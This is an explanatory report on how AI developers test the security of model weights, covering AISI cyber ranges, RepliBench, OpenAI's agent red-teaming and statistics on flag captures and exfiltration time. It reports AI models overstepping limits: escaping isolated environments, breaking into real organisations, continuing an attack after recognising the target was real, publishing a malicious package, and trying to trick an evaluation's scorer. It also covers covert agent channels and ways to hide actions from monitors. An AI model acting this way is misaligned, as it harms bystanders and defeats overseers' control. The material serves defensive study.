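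Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope because of the insider exclusion. He argued that people with access at a partner company can count as insiders, citing the US government's definition of insider threats.

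Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the policy that way. He had expected the exclusion to cover perhaps 50 to 100 people, and thought Karnofsky's reading would extend it to 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky then said he meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". This narrower reading excluded far fewer people, but it contradicted part of his first answer, because ASL-3 protections now had to stop attacks by data-centre technicians without that authorisation. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, but he added that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

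Another commenter defended the cloud companies, citing Amazon. Amazon builds its Nitro servers so that no employee, however privileged, can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka was unconvinced because attackers with unlimited access to hardware have often broken in. He guessed that a mildly sophisticated team could take unencrypted weights from a typical rack.

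A different objection applies even if every cloud employee is honest. One commenter pointed out that criminals routinely break in by taking over an insider's account. A criminal who has stolen an engineer's login can do much the same things as a dishonest engineer, whom the exclusion removes from the threat model. If the exclusion covers a large share of a company's technical staff, it's hard to see how the company can be highly protected against organised crime, which the policy puts in scope.

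Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote defining insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and a separate clause covers partners' environments. For there to be a breach, though, a cloud company's staff would also have to be able to get the weights out. On that question the two sides relied on impressions, a design review and the general history of hardware attacks, and nobody cited a test on a server running Claude. Anthropic could in principle run a similar test by loading an open-weight model onto an inference server in a partner's data centre, giving testers a technician's access to the building, and seeing whether they could read the model from memory. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that partners must have penetration testing among their controls, but not what those tests cover.

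Karnofsky said he would push to make the next version of the policy clearer. Three months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", and still listed corporate espionage among the threats its ASL-3 security is meant to stop.

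## What has happened when replica environments were attacked?

More results have been published from attacks on replica environments than from attacks on developers' live networks, probably because replica results don't reveal anyone's real weaknesses. Developers have published plans for attacking their own live networks but very few results. Most of the attackers in the replica tests are AI models. Evaluators can reset a replica and repeat the same attack, so they can measure success rates, which they can't do with a single red-team exercise against a company's live network.

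### RepliBench and models that copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 evaluations test the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. A model that did this would be stealing its own weights, so some of these skills are ones a person would also need to steal them.

AISI has tracked 11 of the 20 over time. They cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new machines, and keeping it running there. RepliBench is unusual in giving so much attention to running the weights elsewhere, since most stand-ins test nothing after the theft.

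AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures pool all four problems, so neither is a success rate for taking weights. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, with tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying time from a cloud provider. They struggled to copy themselves onto the machines they had obtained and to stay there. That weakness would hold back a model acting alone, but not a state that already has servers and engineers.

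The stand-in here was a simplified task. AISI warns that success on RepliBench doesn't guarantee success at the real action, and that a model in the real world would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. Having to chain actions can greatly reduce the chance of success. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, and only one try at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

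These results are out of date. In mid-2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert a little over an hour. By May 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. Those tasks come from a different suite, so they don't give a new RepliBench score, but 60% is very likely too low for current models.

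### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a company's internal systems. AISI built it to test whether a model can chain many steps together. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The attacker has to scout the network, exploit its flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

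*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from these tests, gives the final objective as exfiltrating sensitive data from a protected internal database. The study groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches. AISI describes the attack as ending in "full network takeover". Both descriptions may well fit the same last steps, but a takeover alone doesn't show theft, because an attacker can control a network without taking any data out of it. Neither of AISI's posts on the results gives the amount of data in the database. The scoring described gives credit for reaching the data and doesn't depend on moving a large volume of it.

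The evaluators gave each model a standard set of hacking tools and a simple program that let it run commands, read the output and decide what to do next. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

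By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed on this range, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so its ability to attack the industrial part wasn't tested.

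Ten attempts are too few to rank models closely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the change from April to May could be partly luck. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for why no model had finished the range before April and two had by May. AISI found that the models kept making progress up to the 100-million-token cap, and it expects they would do better with more tokens.

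A 30% success rate is low for an attacker who gets one chance, but an attacker who could try five times with the same odds each time would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Whether a real attacker gets five chances depends on what happens after a failure, and in The Last Ones failure has no consequences. AISI says that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. The networks are also small, and the model starts with access to them, so it skips the first stage of a theft.

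AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. This seems right, and it limits how much the result tells us about weight theft, because a developer that meets even the middle of RAND's scale has monitoring, restricted interfaces to the weights and people who respond to alerts. The Last Ones shows that a model can do the long, tedious middle of an intrusion, moving from the first machine to the target, so defenders can no longer count on that part taking a skilled person several days.

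AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring, software that watches individual machines for signs of attack, and real-time response to incidents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND similarly write in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments now probably need active defenders, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They add that such tests cost more, are more complex to build and depend on how skilled the defenders are. That dependence makes the scores harder to interpret. If a model gets through a defended range in 1 of 10 attempts, the reader needs to know whether the defenders were a dozen experienced analysts on full alert or one contractor watching a dashboard.

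### OpenAI's copies of its own infrastructure

The company in AISI's The Last Ones is fictional. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had AI agents attack copies of its own research systems, which is much closer to a test of a real developer's defences.

The tests followed an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had cut off from the live internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, look for weaknesses in its research environments.

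According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agents attacked isolated copies of the infrastructure, and OpenAI gave them code and configuration details. An outside thief would normally have to steal that information first. Providing it saves time and makes the test harder on the defenders. RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for providing it.

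*OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) lists three things the agents tried to do: reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with other agents from which OpenAI had isolated them. For the third, the stand-in was a synthetic secret, invented data that one agent had to pass to another. Such a secret has no value and can be very short, so it resembles a planted flag much more than a dummy checkpoint.

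OpenAI also ran tests that assumed the inner protections had already failed. An agent started outside its sandbox (the restricted space in which it normally runs), past the monitors and in full control of its host machine, and OpenAI checked whether it could still reach the internet. In an ordinary test, a strong first barrier can stop the agent before it reaches the others, so a developer may believe it has several independent layers when only one of them works. RAND's upper security levels depend on counting such layers, so testing them separately is more informative than making one more attempt from the outside.

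ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape some of the virtual machines that enclose agents, and ways for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences. It resumed training on 1 October.

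Tom's Hardware reports that in most of the communication tests, OpenAI pointed the agents at a possible channel or gave them a protocol to use, and that most of the channels were slow. The successes show defenders that the channels exist, but an unaided agent might not have found them. A channel that can carry a password may also be too slow to carry a weight file.

OpenAI's negative finding also leaves open the possibility of a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would flag. How safe the second is depends on what happens after the alert. Diario TI reports that on 20 September OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. OpenAI had planned for the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. In a test that ended at detection,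 this would have counted as a successful defence.

OpenAI chose the targets, supplied the attackers and reported the results, so outside evidence is valuable, but there is only a little. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes. This matters because OpenAI's main finding relies on its monitors seeing what the agents do.

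These tests were meant to help contain AI agents, and none of the three objectives involved reading model weights. They are still relevant to weight theft, because a thief with a foothold in the research environment would have to get data past the same outer barrier. Reaching an outside server from a faithful replica would show about as much as getting a small canary file out.

OpenAI has since made the practice permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes continuous red-teaming by teams of the company's strongest models, with the same three aims. Heavy red-teaming of this kind is now part of OpenAI's safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. The research clusters now have no live internet access, although, according to Diario TI, some outside connections remain because staff need them to run and monitor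 experiments. A replica without those connections would make the real system look more closed than it is.

### What a replica leaves out

AISI describes its ranges as easier targets than real networks, and that is surely true of The Last Ones. But most of the features a replica lacks would help an attacker in some ways and hinder it in others.

| Missing from the replica | Why the attack gets easier | Why the attack gets harder |
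|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | There is less to sift through | A large transfer stands out |
| Real staff | Nobody investigates odd behaviour | There is nobody to trick or bribe |
| Forgotten systems | There are fewer dead ends | There are fewer unpatched machines and old accounts |
| Scale | There are fewer machines to search | There are fewer copies of the weights to find |
| Live alarms | The attacker can be as noisy as it likes | No effect |

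Background traffic matters most in the last step of a theft, when the thief reads the weights. On a real network, this can look like an inference server loading the model. In a quiet replica, the same read could be the largest event of the day, so a monitor that catches it there may miss it in production. A developer can generate artificial traffic, but then the test partly measures how well that traffic imitates the company's normal activity.

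Staff are hard to simulate because they both respond to alerts and give attackers a way in. The LastPass breach went through an employee's personal computer, which people building a replica of the company's network would be unlikely to think of. Replicas leave out dishonest employees and careless suppliers for the same reason. Giving the attacker an employee's account at the start, like a leg-up in a live test, doesn't make up for these omissions.

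Whether a replica includes forgotten systems depends on how the developer builds it. Cloning the running machines also copies their mistakes, including old accounts and wrong settings, while rebuilding the network from code and documentation reproduces only what the engineers think they have. An error like the configuration error of 20 September could therefore appear in a clone but not in a rebuild. Neither method would include a copy of the weights that a researcher left somewhere nobody has listed. The live tests that central banks require have an advantage here, since the testers attack the real network.

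A replica's scale affects how long an attack takes as well as how difficult it is. A replica built to test access doesn't need full-size checkpoints, and its network links and storage may be smaller too. An attacker might then take a few minutes to find and read a file that would take hours to read in production, where each extra hour gives someone another chance to notice. Only a replica with full-volume dummy data and realistic links can test how long the attack would take and whether anyone would notice.

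Live alarms include everything that has to happen after a detection, and the September incident showed that these steps can fail even when the detection works. A replica could have the same monitoring software as production and still not show whether an alert reaches someone at four in the morning, or whether that person has the authority to stop an expensive training run.

An attacker's success in a replica without defenders is weak evidence that the same attack would work against a guarded network. Failure in a freshly built replica is also weak evidence that the real network is secure, because the builders may have left out the easy ways in.

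### When the replica was not sealed

A replica can also fail by being connected to the world it is supposed to imitate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases.

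Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so three organisations were affected in all. The earliest incidents dated from April.

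All six runs were capture-the-flag tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Each had a fictional scenario, and Anthropic's prompt told the model that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company knew. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

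In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic calls the most serious impact it identified. In every run the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

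In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

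Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It later abandoned that conclusion, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took to mean that the environment was staged. When automated scanners began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the test. Realistic modern cyber ranges contribute to this kind of error, because a model in a good simulation is supposed to see convincing companies, websites and certificates. Anthropic makes this point too, but also says that the lengths to which the model went to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

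In the third incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It later worked out that the machine it had entered had no connection to the challenge, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The scenarios differed, and the evidence that a target was real came at different points and in different forms. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That description fits the false prompt and the open connection well, but it fits the four Opus 4.7 runs less well, since that model continued after it had identified the target as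 real in its own reasoning.

The incidents were also accidental attacks on live organisations whose defenders had no warning. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions, though PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically. A range without defenders may therefore be a fair imitation of some ordinary companies. But the sample is heavily skewed towards weak targets, since a model that tries thousands will end up inside one of the weakest. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and the incidents don't show how well a frontier developer's weight storage would resist attack.

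The faults that let the models out were basic too. Anthropic says that either company could have checked every path to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs during the runs, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review and first saw signs of the problem. Using a stand-in for the weights does not protect bystanders from the attacker. Anthropic now argues that evaluation environments should meet the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

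Cutting a replica off from the internet completely makes a test less realistic. OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the public internet in two sets of tests by outside evaluators, Irregular and AISI. Irregular had intended its flag challenges to be isolated, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on in its cyber ranges so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

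OpenAI's compromise for training and most testing is an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web that agents can browse and search without touching a live site. In a test of weight theft, this lets the attacker look things up but gives it nowhere to send the stolen file. A sealed replica would also need an internal server to stand in for the thief's machine, and a file sent there would never cross the developer's real connection to the internet.

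## What does capturing a flag prove, and what does it leave untested?

A red team that captures a flag has carried out part of a theft. To judge how likely a complete theft is, a developer also has to consider the steps that the testers didn't attempt. The chance of a theft is three chances multiplied together:

chance of theft = chance of access × chance of a usable read, given access × chance of undetected exfiltration, given the read

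Access means getting into the organisation and reaching a system that holds the weights. A usable read means copying all of the weights in decrypted form. Exfiltration counts as undetected if the thief gets the whole file out before the defenders notice and cut the connection. The formula omits running the weights elsewhere because a state would rarely fail at it.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the formula is exact even when the steps are related, such as when one stolen administrator's account gives access to several systems. The probabilities depend on the attacker and the period. At a laboratory where a criminal group has a 1% chance of gaining access in a year, a state agency might have a 30% chance.

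A planted flag, or a hash of a requested block, measures access and at best the read. Neither tells the testers much about exfiltration.

### Two laboratories

Two imaginary laboratories face the same attacker. Laboratory A has weak outer defences but tight control of outgoing traffic, and laboratory B has the reverse.

| | Access | Usable read | Undetected exfiltration | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
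| Laboratory A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Laboratory B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2% |

If 20 red teams as skilled as the attacker tried to capture a flag at each laboratory, they would capture about ten at A and two at B. A would look five times as exposed as B, but a thief would succeed 3.6 times as often at B as at A.

A difference in transfer time is enough to produce the gap between 0.05 and 0.9. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models the chance of getting the weights out as (1 − *p*) to the power *T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. If *p* is 10%, a one-day transfer succeeds 90% of the time and a 28-day transfer about 5% of the time. So A and B could have identical monitoring and differ only in how fast data can leave.

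The flag results would also mislead B's engineers about what to fix. Halving the chance of access would cut the chance of theft to 3.6%. Slowing outgoing transfers until B matched A on exfiltration would cut it to 0.4%, but a flag test would give them no reason to try that.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests access and exfiltration separately when it attacks organisations at their request. Its red team first tries to reach sensitive systems that the organisation has chosen. It later carries out 13 conspicuous actions to see whether anyone reacts, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data to an outside server.

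In the 2022 exercise that CISA (2023) describes, the red team failed to reach either of its two target servers. The team then sent a gigabyte of data out of the network, and the organisation reported no reaction to that or to nine of the team's other actions. If the two servers had been flags, the organisation would have passed the test despite this lack of reaction.

The organisation in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* did worse on access and better on exfiltration. The red team reached several sensitive systems. The team's first attempt to send out the gigabyte failed, probably because a proxy (a server that relays and filters outgoing traffic) blocked it. The second attempt worked, and some hours later the defenders blocked the domain the team was using and removed its access to the machine. The 1.05-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits is more than 500 times as large as the gigabyte,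 so a thief might still have been sending it when the defenders cut the connection.

Neither organisation was an AI developer, and a test with one gigabyte of data is a poor guide to the theft of terabytes. But these two exercises still show that an organisation's result on access can be a bad predictor of its result on exfiltration.

### What a capture proves

A capture proves that at least one path to the flag existed during the test, and that people with the testers' skills, time and budget could follow it. The result matters even if the testers were lucky, because a thief also needs only one path.

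A capture is strong evidence that a path exists, but one capture in one attempt is weak evidence of how easy that path is to find. That result rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, because at any lower rate a capture on the first try would happen less than one time in 20.

Testers often get help in capturing a flag, and Nevo argues in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that developers should resist the temptation to discount the result for that reason. No red team can match the resources of the most capable states, so he would make up for the gap by giving testers privileges: credentials that a strong attacker could probably obtain, a description of the defences, and perhaps three "cards", each of which lets the team treat one hard system as beaten, as if it had found an unknown flaw there. If the team then succeeds,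 the developer can't object that an attacker without the privileges would have failed, because they represent what a stronger attacker would bring.

Giving testers a privilege means assuming that an attacker would be certain to succeed at that part of gaining access. The result therefore holds only for attackers strong enough to do this themselves.

A red team may also get informal help late in a test. In the second CISA exercise, the defenders closed the red team's connections so effectively that for a time it held only four machines. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems. Eventually it agreed with its contacts at the organisation that the defenders would stop blocking it and only watch, so that the exercise could continue. If the defenders had kept blocking the team, they might have prevented any access it gained after that point.

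Nevo has also heard organisations say that the testers always get in but the defenders always detect them, and he doubts that conclusion. He says organisations usually judge testers on getting in, which gives them little reason to hide, so detecting them doesn't show much about the defenders. He would tie part of the testers' pay to success, reward them for staying unnoticed, and keep the security team from receiving reports of the exercise while it runs.

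### What a failure proves

Medical statisticians have a close equivalent of the uncaptured flag, which is a small drug trial in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest true rate that is still compatible with such a result. If each attempt succeeds with probability π, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − π) to the power *n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

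upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a red team fails in all ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 26%. A network that the team could breach about one time in four would still hold out ten times in a row about one time in 20.

| Failed attempts in a row | True success rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
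| 299 | 1% |

Even after 59 failures in testing, a real attacker could still succeed by trying repeatedly. If the true success rate is 5%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts gets in at least once about 40% of the time. RAND thinks that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, so ten attempts on a frontier developer is plausible, though the defenders would probably learn something from the early failed attempts.

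The top row best fits live red-teaming, because few organisations commission more than one big exercise a year. Counting a 12-week exercise as a single attempt understates the testing, since the testers will have tried many things. But counting every idea as an independent attempt would greatly overstate it, because the same people tried them all, with the same habits and blind spots. The formula suits AI agents better, because ten fresh runs of one model on a replica that the evaluators reset each time are close to independent. The limit then applies only to that model with those tools and that token budget.

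The limit also assumes that the attempts were serious. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a trial reports no harm, reviewers ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to security tests. Nevo's example of an inadequate test is a team getting 30 minutes to hack a system, after which its owner feels safe for five years.

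What a failed attempt shows also depends on what stopped the testers. In CISA's 2022 exercise, a login prompt asking for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one of the two servers. The team had a plan for reaching the other, but that phase of the exercise ended before it could carry the plan out. The first failure is some evidence that the defences work. The second mostly reflects the time limit, and a real intruder with another month might well have got through. CISA's team thought it could have reached both servers.

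Even many failed attempts are weak evidence about attackers who are better than the testers. A method that is out of reach for ten professionals with a $1 million budget may be routine for a state agency. For this reason, RAND estimated the feasibility of each attack method separately for different categories of attacker, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. Testers also usually work under rules against methods such as bribing staff or breaking into employees' homes. Nevo wants red teams to have as much freedom as decency allows, including to attempt physical entry and contact employees, but he accepts that some methods would be immoral to use in a test. Real thieves may use them anyway, and the testers' failures don't show whether those methods would work.

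### When the flag and the weights differ

The flag is usually either easier or harder to reach than the weights, but the argument so far is based on the assumption that the two are equally hard to reach.

| Difference | Effect on the testers | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The flag is in general storage, and the weights are in a restricted cluster | Easier to reach | The weights look more exposed than they are |
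| The flag is unencrypted, and the weights are encrypted | Easier to read | The weights look more exposed than they are |
| Nobody monitors reads of the flag | Easier to take unnoticed | Detection looks worse than it is |
| The flag has an alarm that the weights lack | Harder to take unnoticed | Detection looks better than it is |
| There is one flag, and there are many copies of the weights | Harder to reach | The weights look safer than they are |
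| No program ever uses the flag | Harder to read | The weights look safer than they are |

Testing with an unencrypted flag can overstate the risk of theft if the real weights are encrypted. Suppose a thief who reaches the encrypted weights gets the key one time in five. Testers who reach the flag can read it every time, so a developer who assumes the same is true of the weights overstates the thief's chance of reading them by a factor of five.

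The number of copies has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If a thief has a 5% chance of reaching each copy, and there are 20 copies with independent defences, the chance of reaching at least one is 64%. In practice, the same administrators and login systems protect many of the copies, so the defences aren't independent and the true figure is lower. It is still probably well above the 5% that a test with one flag would suggest, particularly if somebody has forgotten about one of the copies.

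Inference servers have to load the model weights, so some accounts and programs always have permission to read them, and a thief can take over one of those. If no program needs the flag file, a thief can't reach it that way. The flag may therefore be harder to steal than the weights, even if the developer writes the same access rules for both.

A developer can find some of these differences before the test starts. A member of the control team can try to read the flag and a real checkpoint from the same ordinary account, then compare the refusals and alerts. This takes an afternoon and would catch at least the missing encryption and the extra alarm. It wouldn't find forgotten copies, because nobody would know to try them.

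### Flags captured by an unintended route

Capturing a flag proves that the defences under test were beaten only if there is no other way to get it. OpenAI's *o1 system card* describes a 2024 hacking challenge in which a bug stopped the target from starting, but an early version of the o1 model still got the flag through a misconfigured part of the test infrastructure. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym were supposed to exploit flaws in software, but OpenAI found that they tried to get the solutions instead, some by breaking into Hugging Face.

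Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that finding solutions to particular tasks was a secondary reason. Agents had also worked out how the evaluation generated its flags, and a flag that can be guessed doesn't prove access.

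Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An evaluator who plants a flag that can't be reached by the intended route in effect invites a strong agent to look for another route.

The value of a flag captured by a shortcut depends on the purpose of the test. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model can exploit a certain flaw, a shortcut ruins the measurement. In a test of weight security, a shortcut may be the most useful finding, because a thief will take any route that works. OpenAI notes that most of the solutions its o1 models found in hacking challenges were shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen, such as a simple trick where the designers expected an advanced one. The developer has to check whether the same route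 exists in production. A flag found in a forgotten backup reveals a serious problem if the backup system also copies checkpoints, but the developer learns nothing about the security of its weights if the red team finds the flag in an email between two members of the control team.

A capture can come from the wrong system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and OpenAI disclosed a similar case in August 2026. Evaluators learn nothing about their simulated defences from what a model finds on a real website.

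### The case for flags

Access may still be the step that matters most. If a thief who gets in can nearly always read the weights and get them out, the chance of theft is almost the same as the chance of access, and a flag tests almost everything that matters. An organisation like the one CISA tested in 2022, which reported no reaction to an outgoing gigabyte, may be close to that position. In every case, the chance of theft can't exceed the chance of access, because nobody can steal weights without reaching them. At laboratory B, that limit is 10%, however bad its control of outgoing traffic.

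Flag tests also rank laboratories better than the example of A and B suggests. If A and B kept the same chances of access and reading, but each one's chance of exfiltration was unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, B would be the riskier of the two only 10% of the time, so the flag test would rank them correctly 90% of the time. If each laboratory's chance of exfiltration were instead either A's 0.05 or B's 0.9, with even odds, the flag test would rank them wrongly 25% of the time. The second assumption may be more realistic if some developers strictly limit outgoing traffic and others barely limit it.

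*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists two main advantages for defenders of model weights: the weights are large, and the operations and data a model handles are mostly predictable. Both help catch a thief who is moving the weights out, but they do little to keep a thief from getting in. Access is probably the deciding step in stealing a customer database of a few gigabytes. With terabytes of weights, the defenders' best chance may come later, when the thief tries to move them out, which a flag test doesn't cover.

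The practical arguments for flags are stronger. A flag is easy to plant, the result is a yes or no, and testers can try again the next day without anyone having to receive and delete terabytes of data. OpenAI argues in its report on the Hugging Face incident that organisations should have their own AI agents attack their production systems continuously, because those systems change quickly and people keep opening gaps by accident. Small flags suit this kind of testing well. If an agent makes one independent attempt a day, it would have to fail every day for about two months before testers could conclude that its success rate is below 5%, and any change to the network during that time would make the earlier failures weaker evidence. But if the agent first gets in on day 40, the developer can look at what changed since the day before.

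Faults found this way are often easy to fix. At the first organisation CISA tested, one site had not changed the password of an account central to its login system in more than a decade. The second had an alert for new administrator accounts, but it was switched off when the red team created one. Staff turned it on, the team repeated the action, and the alert appeared. That fix improved the network's defences, whatever the test showed about exfiltration.

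The benefit depends on someone fixing the flaw. The second organisation's security staff had told management about outdated software on a web server, and management had accepted the risk. A participant in the organisation's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws, then exploited the software. The staff responded with a filter but set it only to observe attacks. CISA's red team got in through a back door on that server, probably left by the earlier participant.

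## How hard is it to move terabytes out unnoticed?

Most stand-ins don't test the transfer, so what outsiders know about its difficulty comes mainly from arithmetic and small experiments. The time a transfer takes depends on two quantities:

time = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

The example model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, or 16.8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s, a billion bits per second), a thief could send it in about 4.7 hours. At 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s, a million bits per second), which is slower than many home connections, it would take 19 days, and at 1 Mbit/s it would take 194 days.

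| Speed | 16 bits per parameter (2.1 TB) | 4 bits (0.53 TB) | 1 bit (0.13 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours | 18 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 12 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 19 days | 4.9 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 194 days | 49 days | 12 days |

The last column assumes heavy compression, which researchers have tested only on much smaller models.

A thief doesn't need to go unnoticed if the transfer finishes before anyone reacts. OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run of 20 September. A 1 Gbit/s connection would carry 1.1 TB in that time, which is more than the whole example model at 8 bits per weight.

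In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can intervene, for instance because 10,000 compromised servers each send a ten-thousandth of the file. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, by which time the model may be out of date. Defenders want to force thieves towards slow theft.

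### Egress limits

An egress limit is the most direct way to slow a thief down. Ryan Greenblatt worked out a version for AI developers in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he acknowledged that the basic idea wasn't his. The developer would cap the total data that can leave its inference servers. If the cap were low enough, even an attacker who controlled every machine inside couldn't get the weights out over the network.

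A cap is attractive because it needs very little trusted equipment. A developer can't be sure that thousands of servers are free of intruders, but it can put several independent meters, built from different hardware, on one outgoing cable and choose a cable that physically can't carry data quickly. Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, thought a committed company could do this well enough to withstand all but extreme attacks.

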